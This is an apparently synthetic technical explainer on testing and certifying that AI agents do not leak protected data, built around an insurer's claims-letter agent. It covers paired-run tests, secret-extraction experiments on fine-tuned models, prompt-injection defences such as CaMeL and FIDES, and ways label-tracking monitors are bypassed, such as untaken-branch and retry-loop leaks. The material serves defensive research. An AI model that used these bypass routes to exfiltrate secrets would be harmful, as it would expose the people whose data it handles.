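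Hriţcu and colleagues also found that, on a more realistic machine, comparing only the final states of two runs did not expose every planted bug, but comparing the observable parts of the runs along the way did. For the letter agent, this means comparing database queries and tool calls as well as letters. A difference there isn't necessarily a leak, since the claimant can't see the agent's queries, but it shows engineers where the score is having an effect.

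After the tests stopped finding problems, Hriţcu and colleagues wrote a formal proof for the more realistic machine. They found no errors in the machine's rules, but they did find a serious flaw in their definition of which machine states look the same to an observer. The tests had missed this flaw because of an error in the test generator. Random testing can miss a leak if the generator never produces a case that reveals it, or if the comparison treats two different outcomes as equal.

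### Worlds that differ in what the agent has not seen

Yi and colleagues built a paired-run test for their Minecraft system, where the agent should act only on what it has perceived. In ordinary play, the system's records of the world are mostly correct, so a tool that reads the records and one that reads the world directly will usually make the same choices. The test uses pairs of worlds in which the records do not match the world, and runs the same fixed script in both worlds of each pair.

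In a *hidden-difference* pair, the worlds differ in something the character has never seen. The character stands in a closed stone room with an iron pickaxe, and a diamond ore lies outside the walls at one of two sites. The script searches the records for diamond ore and then calls the tool that collects it. A system without a leak finds no record and mines nothing, wherever the ore is. In a control case, the character visits the ore first and the same call then mines it, which rules out that the tool never mines anything.

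In a *false-belief* pair, the character sees something that may then change out of view. In one pair, the character sees a sheep, then a wall goes up in front of it, and the sheep either stays where it was or moves six blocks into a sealed room. If the system has no leak, the character heads for the sheep's old position in both worlds. It has to be wrong in the world where the sheep moved, because going to the right place would require information it doesn't have. In the other pair, the character sees an empty space on its route. Behind a wall, the space then either stays empty or fills with stone, and the route planner should start out treating it as empty in both worlds.

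The seven cases ran once under each of the two rules. The perception-grounded rule limits the records to what the character has perceived, while the loaded-state rule gives the tools everything the server has sent.

| Case | Perception-grounded rule | Loaded-state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ore hidden at the first site | No record; not mined | On record; mined |
| Ore hidden at the second site | No record; not mined | On record; mined |
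| Control: ore seen first | On record; mined | On record; mined |
| Empty space stays empty | Planner starts with empty space | Planner starts with empty space |
| Empty space fills with stone | Planner starts with empty space, wrongly | Planner starts with stone |
| Sheep stays in place | Old position; sheared | Old position; sheared |
| Sheep moves out of view | Old position, wrongly; not sheared | New position; sheared |

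Within a pair, the record and every choice the system makes must match until the character arrives and discovers whether the sheep is there. After that, the results can differ even without a leak, because the sheep gets sheared in only one world.

The loaded-state runs are the positive control. The script mines the hidden ore under the loaded-state rule, so we know that a tool with access to the hidden fact would have used it. If the script had failed to mine the ore under both rules, the ore might have been out of reach, and the pass under the perception-grounded rule would have shown nothing.

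The false-belief pairs catch a leak that the hidden-ore test misses. Suppose a tool considers only objects on the character's record but looks up their current positions in the live world. The character would ignore the hidden ore and pass that test, but would walk straight to the sheep's new position and fail the false-belief test. The forged receipts in the insurer's suite work the same way. The agent has seen in the file that the receipts arrived, so a letter asking for them again suggests that something in the system read the investigators' newer record.

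The tests probe the calls that any agent would have to use, so they involve no language model. Yi and colleagues fixed the expected result of each run in advance, and every run met it. The script is deterministic, so one run per case is enough, whereas the letter agent needs larger samples. But the cases cover only selected queries and tool decisions. For the rest, Yi and colleagues rely on the system's design and a list of what every call reads.

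A system that recorded nothing would pass the hidden-difference pair, so Yi and colleagues also checked that the records weren't too sparse. Three more cases tested whether the system corrects, drops and adds records when it should. They also compared the system's simulated vision with a denser version while the character walked around. The system recorded all 104 ore blocks that the denser version first detected within 32 blocks of the character and 84 of the 89 first detected farther away.

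### What published suites establish

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's actions and data transfers before they take effect. The main safety suite runs 33 tasks from fixed scripts, with no language model, and counts effects that the agent had no authority to cause, including forbidden changes to files as well as disclosures. Zhang also ran the suite on weakened versions of the system and on a simple wrapper around the tools.

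| Version | Unauthorised effects | Tasks that passed the safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 119 | 33 of 33 |
| Without separate memory areas for each process | 2 of 121 | 31 of 33 |
| Without reduced authority for copied processes | 1 of 120 | 32 of 33 |
| Without approval of individual operations | 0 of 118 | 33 of 33 |
| Simple wrapper | 20 of 29 | 13 of 33 |

The full system also blocked none of the actions it should have allowed, so it didn't pass by refusing everything. The wrapper's failures show that many of the tests can detect a violation. But in the weakened versions, only one or two effects revealed the loss of separate memory areas or of reduced authority, so a small change to the suite might have hidden either loss. Removing the approval step caused no unauthorised effects. Other checks may have stopped the same actions, or the suite may contain no case in which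 approval makes the difference. Either way, these tests give no evidence that the approval step prevents unauthorised effects. Zhang limits the result to the tasks and effects in the suite and says it doesn't estimate risk in open use.

Zhang's tests check what happens when a script attempts particular actions. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine what else a guard would have allowed if the agent had tried it. In one task, an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. At each point in the task, they check whether the guard would allow calls that the task doesn't need, such as checking the account balance or redirecting a different payment to a stranger. An agent may never propose these calls during an ordinary test, which then wouldn't reveal that the guard permits them.

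There are far too many possible calls to try, so Sharma and colleagues sample them up to a limit for each task. They weight each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment, and calculate

$$\text{open privilege} = \frac{\text{weight of the unnecessary calls the guard allows}}{\text{weight of all the unnecessary calls offered}}$$

For example, suppose the sample contains ten reads and one payment, with a total weight of 37. A guard that allows all the reads but blocks the payment scores 10/37, or 27%. A guard that blocks all the reads but allows the payment scores 27/37, or 73%.

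Sharma and colleagues applied this to five guards on the 97 ordinary tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security. Two guards had scores within 0.009 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the agents' task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with one than with the other. The scores also changed when the researchers repeated the same questions and when they changed the model that made the decisions. A score is therefore an estimate for a particular guard, model and sample of calls.

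The weights are a poor fit for leakage because they put reads in the lowest category. At the insurer, reading the investigators' file may be the most serious thing the agent can do, yet a guard that let the agent read it could still score well by blocking every payment. The insurer would have to set its own weights, and even then an unblocked read would show only that a leak is possible.

Evidence that a leak has happened can be much stronger than any of these scores, and germline execution can produce it while a tool is in use. Suppose one copy of a tool holds only what a destination may see, while another also holds protected data. The system delivers the first copy's request and compares it with the request the second copy would have sent. If the two differ, it replays the tool offline to check whether the protected data caused the difference. Aun and colleagues call a confirmed case a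 verified witness, and others can check it by rerunning the same signed tool.

A verified witness is provably never a false alarm if the tool is deterministic under the replay conditions. A tool that makes random choices might send different requests for reasons unrelated to the data. The insurer could therefore get a conclusive witness against its letter-sending tool, which always does the same thing with the same record. A single pair of different letters would not prove a leak in the model that writes them, so the engineers would still need their 160 letters per score.

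## Why passing tests do not prove that nothing leaks

Suppose the letter agent passes the whole suite, the suite catches every deliberate leak in the positive controls, and the engineers have written enough letters to detect a difference of 15 percentage points. The insurer would like to tell its regulator that the agent doesn't leak fraud scores. The test results can't support that statement, however carefully the engineers worked, for the following reasons:

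1. "The agent doesn't leak" is a claim about every run that the insurer permits, with any claim file, any request an employee might type, any state of the agent's memory and any of the 64 scores.
2. A test suite carries out some of those runs.
3. The results of those runs, by themselves, don't determine what happens in any other run.

An agent can therefore pass the suite and still leak. A hypothetical example shows why the third premise holds. A safe agent passes tests on 500 claims. A second agent behaves identically except on one claim outside those 500, where it asks for documents if the score is 33 or more. Both agents produce the same test results, so the insurer can't tell from the results which agent it has.

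*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) proves a general version of this for an auditor who can only submit inputs to a deterministic system and learn whether each one leaks. If there are $N$ possible inputs, an auditor who must never be wrong has to try all $N$ before declaring the system safe, because the last input could still leak after $N-1$ clean results.

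The tests that the engineers did run may also have missed leaks. The engineers judged each run by a leak criterion and a list of channels, and either may be incomplete, so a run could leak the score through a paraphrase or a delay and still pass.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in tests that try to re-identify people from supposedly anonymous data or models. A failed attempt may mean that little information leaks, that the attack was weak, or that the test examined too few records. The paper cites a European Data Protection Board opinion, according to which successful tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

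### Dijkstra's multiplier

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic argument about the limits of testing in 1969. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) describes a computer at his university with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such pairs, or about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

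The circuit in Dijkstra's example would perform only a negligible fraction of all possible multiplications in its lifetime. It still had to be correct for all of them, because nobody could know in advance which ones it would be given. Testing a sample might also miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

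Dijkstra's remark, often quoted without its context, was about mechanisms treated as black boxes. His remedy was to use a mechanism's internal structure to demonstrate that it is correct. The third premise above has the same limit. Test results alone don't establish anything definite about other runs, but they may do so in combination with knowledge of how the system works.

### Twelve conditions and seven tests

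Suppose the agent's handling of a claim depends on 12 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the claim exceeds £10,000, whether the claimant has claimed before and whether the policy is less than a year old. These conditions have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. Engineers who can't test them all might settle for a suite that includes yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no for every pair of conditions.

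Seven tests are enough for this. In the first test, the answer to all 12 conditions is "no". In the other six, each condition is "yes" in four tests and "no" in two, and no two conditions are "yes" in the same four tests. There are 15 ways to choose four tests out of six, which is enough to give each of the 12 conditions a different set.

The six tests cover all four combinations of "yes" and "no" for any two conditions. Both conditions are "no" in the first test. Each is "yes" in four of the six tests, so both are "yes" in at least two. The four tests are not the same for both conditions, so each condition is "yes" in some test where the other is "no".

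Three conditions have eight combinations, however, and seven tests can contain at most seven of them. For every one of the 220 ways to choose three conditions out of 12, the suite therefore misses at least one combination. It can miss more, as this assignment shows:

| Test | Claim over £10,000 | Earlier claim | Policy under a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
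| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes |

The seven test claims cover every pair of values, but none is a large claim by a repeat claimant on a new policy. Suppose the harness loads the investigators' record only when all three conditions hold, and the agent then lets the fraud score affect its letter. If the engineers run each of the seven claims with scores of 20 and 50, the two letters for each claim will match. The agent will still leak the scores of claimants who meet all three conditions, who are probably the people investigators care about most.

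The engineers could add tests to cover every combination of three conditions, but a leak might depend on four. Covering every combination of the 12 conditions requires all 4,096 tests.

### When one test can stand for many

Testers often divide the possible inputs into classes that they expect the system to treat alike, then test one input from each class. The result for that input holds for the whole class if the system treats every input in the class alike, but somebody has to prove that it does.

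For ordinary code, the proof can be easy. The sending tool, for example, encloses a checklist for scores of 33 or more. If an engineer reads the code and confirms that it uses the score only in that one comparison, then the tool treats all scores from 1 to 32 the same way, and likewise all scores from 33 to 64. Two runs, one from each range, are then enough to show what the tool does with a given claim under all 64 scores, but only because the engineer has checked the code.

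In his 1969 working paper *Structured programming*, Dijkstra calculates how much work such reasoning can save. A program with 12 successive if-statements has 4,096 possible routes, and following 12 statements along every route takes $12 \times 4{,}096 = 49{,}152$ steps of reasoning. If the program's structure lets a reader establish the overall effect of each if-statement separately, the reasoning takes two steps per statement plus 12 to combine the results, or 36 in total.

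Nobody can yet identify where in a language model it compares the score with 33. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in a prompt's wording as one way language models are unreliable. Two accounts of a burst pipe that look equivalent to an engineer may still lead the agent to write different letters. Equivalence classes remain a sensible way to choose varied tests, but without a proof of equivalence, a pass on one claim doesn't show that the agent would pass on the others in its class.

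### What 256 prompts miss

To measure how much a partial test misses, Feng and Stiller built 48 targets for which they could find every leak. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise invented 16-character secrets and to refuse certain kinds of request for them. They used eight secrets and three levels of refusal training for each model.

For each secret, the experiment used 4,096 prompts, covering every combination of eight options for each of four components: the role framing, the request, the form of the answer and the circumstances. A reply counted as a leak if it contained the whole secret, even if other characters were inserted between the secret's characters or it was written in base64, a common text encoding. The models always chose the most probable next token, so there was no deliberate randomness.

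When Feng and Stiller ran every prompt individually, 30 of the 48 targets leaked at least once. Some leaked often, on as many as 722 of the 4,096 prompts, but four leaked on exactly one. The 16 controls, which paired the secrets with the original models, never leaked.

They then calculated what a smaller test would have found. If $w$ of $N$ prompts leak and an auditor picks $B$ different prompts at random, the probability of missing every leak is

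$$\frac{\binom{N-w}{B}}{\binom{N}{B}}$$

If the auditor tests 256 prompts per target, it would miss every leak in an expected 41.06% of the 30 leaking targets, or about 12. Most of these would be among the 13 targets with seven or fewer leaking prompts. For a target with only one leaking prompt, the probability of a miss is $1 - 256/4{,}096$, or about 94%. To find that prompt with 95% probability, the auditor would have to test 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts.

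Feng and Stiller also tried two less random ways of choosing prompts. One covered the options for each component evenly. The other favoured options that had already produced leaks on the same target. The table shows the share of leaking targets that each method missed. The random column gives exact expected values, and the other two give medians over ten repetitions.

| Prompts per target | Random choice | Even spread | Guided by earlier leaks |
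|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81% | 80% | 77% |
| 32 | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| 64 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 128 | 52% | 50% | 53% |
| 256 | 41% | 43% | 43% |

With 256 prompts, the guided method found about 28% of a target's leaking prompts on average, compared with 6% for random choice. But it has no earlier leaks to guide it until it finds the first one, so it had little advantage on the targets where leaks were hardest to find. An insurer whose testers report hundreds of leaks might think the testers' method is thorough, even though most of those leaks could come from a few badly leaking parts of the system.

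A more flexible search also missed many secrets. It rewrote its prompts and favoured those whose replies contained longer pieces of the true secret, an advantage an outsider wouldn't have. Across 423 targets built on versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4, the average share of secrets it failed to recover fell from 82% after 16 prompts to 51% after 256. The complete check also covered 30 of these targets. The search had failed on 15 of the 30 after 256 prompts, and the complete check found leaks in ten of those 15.

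These percentages come from secrets planted in fine-tuned open-weight models, and the search results also depend on the search method. The share of leaks missed at an insurer depends on how rare they are, which the insurer doesn't know.

### Trying everything

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* objects to Dijkstra's remark on the grounds that trying every input proves a function correct if the set of inputs is finite. Even a partial test shows whether the function is correct for the inputs it covers.

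The objection is right, and the complete check illustrates it. For the 18 targets that never leaked when the models received one prompt at a time, Feng and Stiller can state that none of the 4,096 prompts produced a leak under that criterion and those running conditions. This is called certification, which means establishing that a stated leakage bound holds for every input in a declared domain.

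Whether a test finds a leak can depend on how the prompts are run. Language models often process several prompts at once, in a batch, to save time. Feng and Stiller ran all the prompts both individually and in batches of eight, and 30 targets leaked in the individual run and 31 in the batched run. The additional target, a Qwen3-8B model with the most extensive refusal training, leaked on one prompt. Across all 48 targets, 2,658 combinations of target and prompt leaked in at least one of the two runs, and 342 of these (13%) leaked in only one. A likely cause is that batching changes how the computer rounds intermediate results, which can change the next token when two candidates are almost equally probable.

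Repeating the individual run in the same order reproduced every output exactly, so the differences weren't random noise. But an insurer that rents a model from a cloud provider may have no control over which other requests share its batch. It could test every prompt on its list and still get a different reply to one of them when the model is in use.

The same Qwen3-8B target also shows how much the result depends on the declared domain. The flexible search, which wasn't limited to the 4,096 prompts, recovered the target's secret. That search also ran the model differently, so the new wording may not be the only reason it succeeded.

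For the letter agent, even the 12 conditions are expensive to exhaust. At the earlier figure of about 160 letters for each of two scores, all 4,096 combinations would take

$$4{,}096 \times 2 \times 160 = 1{,}310{,}720$$

letters. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each comparison, a perfectly safe agent would raise about 205 of them. The claim file also contains the claimant's own account of what happened. If this were a single sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be $10^{30}$ possible accounts.

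### What a clean sample can bound

A random sample can give a statistical guarantee without covering everything. Suppose a fraction $\mu$ of all inputs leaks, and the engineers draw $k$ inputs independently at random. The probability that they see no leak is $(1-\mu)^k$. If that probability is below 5%, a clean sample would be surprising, so the engineers can rule out such values of $\mu$ with 95% confidence. The largest fraction they can't rule out is

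$$1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

For $k = 256$, this is about 1.16%. The bound is slightly lower if the engineers draw 256 different prompts from a list of 4,096, but a sample with no leaks is still compatible with 46 leaking prompts. In the experiment, 20 of the 30 leaking targets had 46 or fewer, so a clean sample of 256 would rule out only leak rates as high as those of the other 10.

The bound falls slowly as the sample grows. Suppose the insurer plants a canary next to the score and finds it in none of 3,000 randomly chosen letters. The insurer can then be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of letters contain the canary. If it sends 50,000 letters a year, that still allows up to about 50 leaks a year.

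The bound may be enough for some purposes, but it applies only to the average over the inputs the engineers sampled from. If the insurer starts to handle a new kind of claim, the old sample doesn't cover it. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random. Someone who finds one of the 46 leaking prompts can reuse it, so a leak can work every time even when the average is low.

The same average can include a large risk to particular people. Brännvall and colleagues raise this problem for the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, which require the risk of re-identification to be insignificant for every individual. Tests usually gain statistical power by combining many records, but they provide much less evidence about the risk to any one person. At the insurer, all 50 leaking letters might go to claimants with joint policies.

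The calculation also assumes that the test detects every leak. If it catches only 88% of them, the bound in the example rises from about 50 letters to about 57. False alarms can also hide leaks, as an example from Brännvall and colleagues shows. Suppose a test is used to identify whose records a developer used to train a model, and it wrongly flags one record in a thousand. With 1,000 training records, the developer should expect about one flag even if nothing leaks, and a few more wouldn't stand out. The test could therefore miss a leak that affects several people in a thousand. Brännvall and colleagues propose that testers measure this detection limit in advance, on cases with known answers, and report it with the result.

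### Why finding a leak is easier than certifying that there is none

An auditor who can read the system's complete description, including the model's weights, may do better than sampling. Feng and Stiller therefore ask how much computation such an auditor needs. They assume a limited prompt length, a fixed way of generating replies and a program that judges whether each reply leaks.

In a system without randomness, an auditor can quickly check whether a given prompt causes a leak by running it and looking at the reply. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether a leaking prompt exists in such a system is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in NP. A fast method that worked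 for every such system would also solve every other problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any such method exists.

The proof uses a system in which finding a leak means solving a logical puzzle. In the insurer example, suppose the agent reveals the score only if a claim meets every requirement on a long list, where each requirement can be met in up to three ways. One might be "the receipts are missing, or the policy is new, or the claim is *not* over £10,000". Finding a claim that triggers the leak then means satisfying the whole list at once, which is a standard NP-complete problem. A computer can try all 4,096 combinations of 12 yes-or-no conditions, but 300 conditions have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

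Certifying that no prompt leaks is the opposite problem, and it is co-NP-complete. A leaking prompt is a short proof that a system is unsafe. Some safe systems may have short proofs of their safety, but if all of them did, NP would equal co-NP, which most computer scientists also doubt.

Feng and Stiller's criterion applies to one reply at a time, whereas the insurer's rule requires comparing letters written under different scores. The construction still works if the agent is deterministic. In this case, the agent asks for documents at scores of 33 or more, but only for claims that meet every requirement on the list. It violates noninterference exactly when some claim can meet all the requirements. A witness consists of such a claim and two scores, and is again easy to check.

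Randomness makes certification harder if the rule tolerates some leakage. Suppose the rule lets the agent reveal the score in at most 1% of its letters about any claim. A letter that reveals the score proves that the probability of a leak is above zero, but not that it is above 1%. To determine exactly whether the agent stays within the limit for even one claim, the auditor may have to count how many of the model's $2^m$ possible random choices lead to a leak, where $m$ is the number of random bits the model uses.

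Feng and Stiller prove that certification is then co-NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete for every fixed rational limit strictly between 0 and 1. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all random choices lead to a given result. Even an auditor who could answer such questions instantly would still have to show that no prompt causes leaks more often than the limit allows. With a limit of zero, certification is only co-NP-complete, and in that sense easier than with a limit of 1%, because one leaking run is enough to disprove safety.

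Much of the additional difficulty comes from probabilities very close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the auditor knows that either one claim leaks in more than 15% of runs or no claim leaks in more than 5%. Given a suspicious claim, the auditor can tell these cases apart in 400 runs with an error probability below 14%. But the auditor still has to find the suspicious claim, and in practice there may be no such gap.

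### Hard in general, easier for some systems

These are worst-case results. They make it unlikely that one fast method can certify every system. A particular system may still be easy to certify, and Feng and Stiller identify several types that are.

The simplest type adds up points. Suppose the 12 conditions each add or subtract points, and a tool opens the investigators' record only if the total reaches 20. An engineer can find the highest possible total by adding up only the positive points. If that total is 18, no claim can reach 20, so the engineer doesn't need to test all 4,096 combinations of conditions.

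A similar shortcut works for a very restricted form of attention, the mechanism by which current language models combine information from different positions in a text. An attention head computes a weighted average over those positions. In Feng and Stiller's simplest case, one head's average directly determines whether the system gives a leaking answer, which happens when

$$\beta + \frac{A}{B} > 0$$

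$\beta$ is a constant, and $A$ and $B$ are sums with one term for each token. Since $B$ is positive, multiplying the inequality by $B$ gives $A + \beta B > 0$, and the left side is again a sum with one term per token. The auditor can choose the worst token at each position and add up the results, as with the points.

The method still works if the system first processes short stretches of neighbouring tokens, as long as their length grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. With two layers that each combine information from the whole text, the effect of one token can depend on all the earlier ones, so the auditor can no longer choose each token separately. Certification is then co-NP-complete again, even with one head per layer.

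Restricting the randomness also helps. If a program calculates a table of possible replies and their probabilities, then makes a single random draw, the auditor can add up the probabilities of the leaking replies. Certification is then in co-NP, so tolerating some leakage no longer adds the counting problem. But language models usually draw one token at a time, and each draw affects the calculation of the next. Feng and Stiller show that this can bring the counting problem back.

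None of these shortcuts covers a language model like the one that writes the insurer's letters, which has many heads and many layers that read the whole text. The hardness proofs don't show that such a model is hard to certify either, because they use specially constructed systems, and Feng and Stiller's experiments on Qwen3 don't test the theorems. A particular model may still be easy to certify, but an auditor relying on this would have to find the structure that makes it easy and prove that the model has it.

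The insurer can also add a filter, described by Feng and Stiller, that checks every reply against the leak criterion and replaces any that fails with a fixed safe reply. If the filter works correctly and nothing can bypass it, no prompt can make the agent send a reply that fails the criterion, however complicated the model is. This guarantee covers only leaks that the criterion recognises. The agent sends its polite request for receipts only when the score is 33 or more, so the request leaks information about the score, but the filter would let it through because nothing in its text fails the criterion.

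## Tracking information with labels

Information-flow control tracks which data influences an agent's output, such as a letter asking for receipts, while the system runs. A filter that reads only the finished letter can't tell why the agent asked for them. Information-flow control labels each piece of data, works out a label for everything computed from it, and checks the labels before anything leaves the system. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics for ordinary programs in 1976, and several groups have since adapted it to agents.

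### Following the score through a program

We can start with two labels, *public* for what the claimant may see and *secret* for what the claimant may not. Public data may flow to a secret place, but secret data may not flow to a public one. We write this order as public $\sqsubseteq$ secret.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as both of their labels. Researchers call this label the join and write it with the symbol $\sqcup$. The join of public and secret is secret. A set of labels is a lattice if any two labels have a join and a highest label at or below both.

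Larger lattices can record who may read something. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that are sets of permitted readers and are joined by keeping only the readers they share. If a receipt has the label {claimant, clerk} and a legal memo has {clerk, investigator}, a note that draws on both gets {clerk}, a label neither document had.

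At the insurer, the harness labels the score of 57 as secret when the database returns it. Suppose a tool then divides 57 by 64 and writes "89%" into a draft. A search for "57" would not flag the draft, but the harness labels it secret because it contains a result calculated from a secret value. The claimant may receive only public information, so the harness checks the label before the tool sends the draft and blocks it.

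The tool that encloses a checklist for scores of 33 or more is harder to catch, because the checklist is a standard document with a public label. The harness therefore also keeps a label for the branch the program is in, known as the program-counter label or $pc$. When the program tests the score, $pc$ becomes secret until the branch ends, and everything the program does in the branch inherits that label. If an action uses the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its label is

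$$\ell = pc \sqcup \ell(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

and the harness allows the action only if $\ell \sqsubseteq$ public. Enclosing the checklist fails this check.

The same method can track whether data is trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that integrity labels often have just two values, trusted and untrusted, and that anything computed from untrusted data is labelled untrusted. The insurer could then forbid the agent to approve a payment based on text an outsider wrote. Defences against prompt injection rely mostly on this kind of label.

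A language model doesn't fit these rules easily, because nobody can say which words in the context window influenced which words in the reply. The safe choice is to give the reply the join of all the labels in the window. Once the score is in the window, every later letter is labeled secret, even one the agent would have written whatever the score. By the theorem of Pandey and colleagues, a monitor that checks single runs has to accept such false alarms. But they would make the letter agent useless, so designers try to keep restricted data out of the window of the model that makes the decisions.

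### A planner and a quarantined reader

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a way to do this called the *dual-LLM pattern*. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads that data and returns values.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds labels to this split. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. For the burst pipe claim, the program might fetch the claim file, have the quarantined model list the missing receipts, and send a letter. If the claimant's account contains the sentence "approve this claim in full", the quarantined model may return a wrong list, but it can't add a step to the program.

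The wrong list could still do damage. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the split alone doesn't protect the data passing through the plan, since hostile text can change what the quarantined model returns. The model's answer can also expose secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which the attacker decides how the quarantined model answers and the answer may depend on everything in the query. If a query contained both the claimant's email and the fraud score, even a choice between two subject lines could reveal whether the score is high.

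CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. These tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, follow the values through the program. When the program calls a tool, a policy written for that tool checks them. The subject line would carry the score's restriction, so the program couldn't send it to the claimant. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) notes that individually written policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't, but that the guarantee is then only as good as each policy.

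FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, lets its planner continue to read results and decide what to do next. It keeps a label for the planner's whole context and checks that label and the arguments' labels before any consequential tool call. If a result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model extract information from it in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

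Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of monitoring can enforce *explicit secrecy* together with safety rules about single runs. Explicit secrecy prevents protected data from being copied or computed into what an observer receives. It is weaker than noninterference because it allows the data to affect which steps the program takes. They argue that explicit secrecy is enough to stop most practical prompt injections, which usually try to send data somewhere or trigger an action. It isn't enough for the insurer, whose agent can leak the score by choosing whether to ask for receipts.

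FIDES also has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, on the grounds that a yes or no can carry little information. The answer to "Is the score 33 or more?" is such a value, so with the exception on, a series of similar questions could reveal the score. The exception was switched off in the published evaluation.

On the security benchmark AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when it had suitable policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. With policy checks on, FIDES completed more tasks on average than a basic planner, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, because hiding data in variables left the planner free to act. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

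### The branch that didn't run

Labels that follow a running program can miss a leak even when the harness keeps a label for the current branch. J. S. Fenton described an example in 1974, and a version for the insurer has six lines:

```
x = (score > 32)
y = true
z = true
if x then y = false
if y then z = false
send z to the claimant
```

The score is secret, so $x$ is secret. The variables $y$ and $z$ start out public. The harness follows the rules above and updates a variable's label whenever the program assigns it a value.

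| Step | Score of 57 ($x$ is true) | Score of 20 ($x$ is false) |
|---|---|---|
| After the first three lines | $y$ true, public; $z$ true, public | $y$ true, public; $z$ true, public |
| if x then y = false | Runs: $y$ false, secret | Skipped: $y$ true, public |
| if y then z = false | Skipped: $z$ true, public | Runs: $z$ false, public |
| send z | Sends "true" | Sends "false" |

In both columns, $z$ equals $x$ and is public. The claimant learns whether the score is above 32 from a message that passed the label check.

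When the score is 20, $y$ stays true, which reveals that $x$ is false. But $y$ also stays public, because the harness changes labels only when an assignment runs, and this assignment didn't run. The second test then looks harmless because it depends on a public variable.

Most of the insurer's tests would miss this. A canary next to the score never appears in the output. An inspector who checks the label on every outgoing message finds each one correct under the harness's rules. The harness blocks the test suite's positive control, the tool that encloses a checklist when the score is 33 or above, because it acts inside the secret branch. An engineer could conclude from this that the tracking works.

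A paired-run test with scores of 20 and 50 finds the leak because the two runs produce different messages, "false" and "true". An engineer could also find it without running the code, by checking what *both* outcomes of each conditional test could change.

One repair is to do that check automatically before the program starts, and make $y$ secret whether or not its assignment will run. Another is to stop the program whenever it is about to change a public variable inside a secret branch. The program then stops at the fourth line and sends nothing if the score is 57, but runs to the end and sends "false" if the score is 20.

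Stopping still reveals that the score is above 32, but termination-insensitive noninterference allows this kind of leak, and many designers accept it.

### Two leaks in CaMeL

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL has the untaken-branch problem. In its example, an agent manages a bank account whose balance is secret. If a program sends an email only when the balance is above a threshold, CaMeL blocks the email because it depends on a secret test. But if the program uses the test to change a variable, CaMeL raises that variable's label only when the assignment runs. A program built like the one above can then send an email that depends on the balance.

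The other leak is in CaMeL's retry loop, ordinary Python code that runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. When a program fails, the loop has the model write another one, and each attempt starts with clean labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on secret data, but the loop passes that result on without a label, so repeated attempts can extract an entire secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors error messages, which limits the leak but gives no formal guarantee.

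Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a text template produced text labeled as trusted. An insurer that fills in letter templates would encounter this problem every day.

It is hard to tell how much these flaws matter in practice. CaMeL's planner writes its program before reading any untrusted data, so an outsider can't easily make it write code that leaks. With policy checks on, CaMeL also blocked every attack in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed. The flaws matter more for the claim that a system doesn't leak, because CaMeL has no theorem that would have ruled them out and its benchmark scores didn't reveal them.

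### Labelled conversations

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every rule for running a program passes the labels on. They built it on the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, so it has few enough rules to prove properties of them all.

The conversation with the language model has a label too. Sending a secret message makes the whole conversation secret, including every later reply. If a reply contains program code, the code runs with the conversation's label as its $pc$, so nothing it computes can have a less restrictive label.

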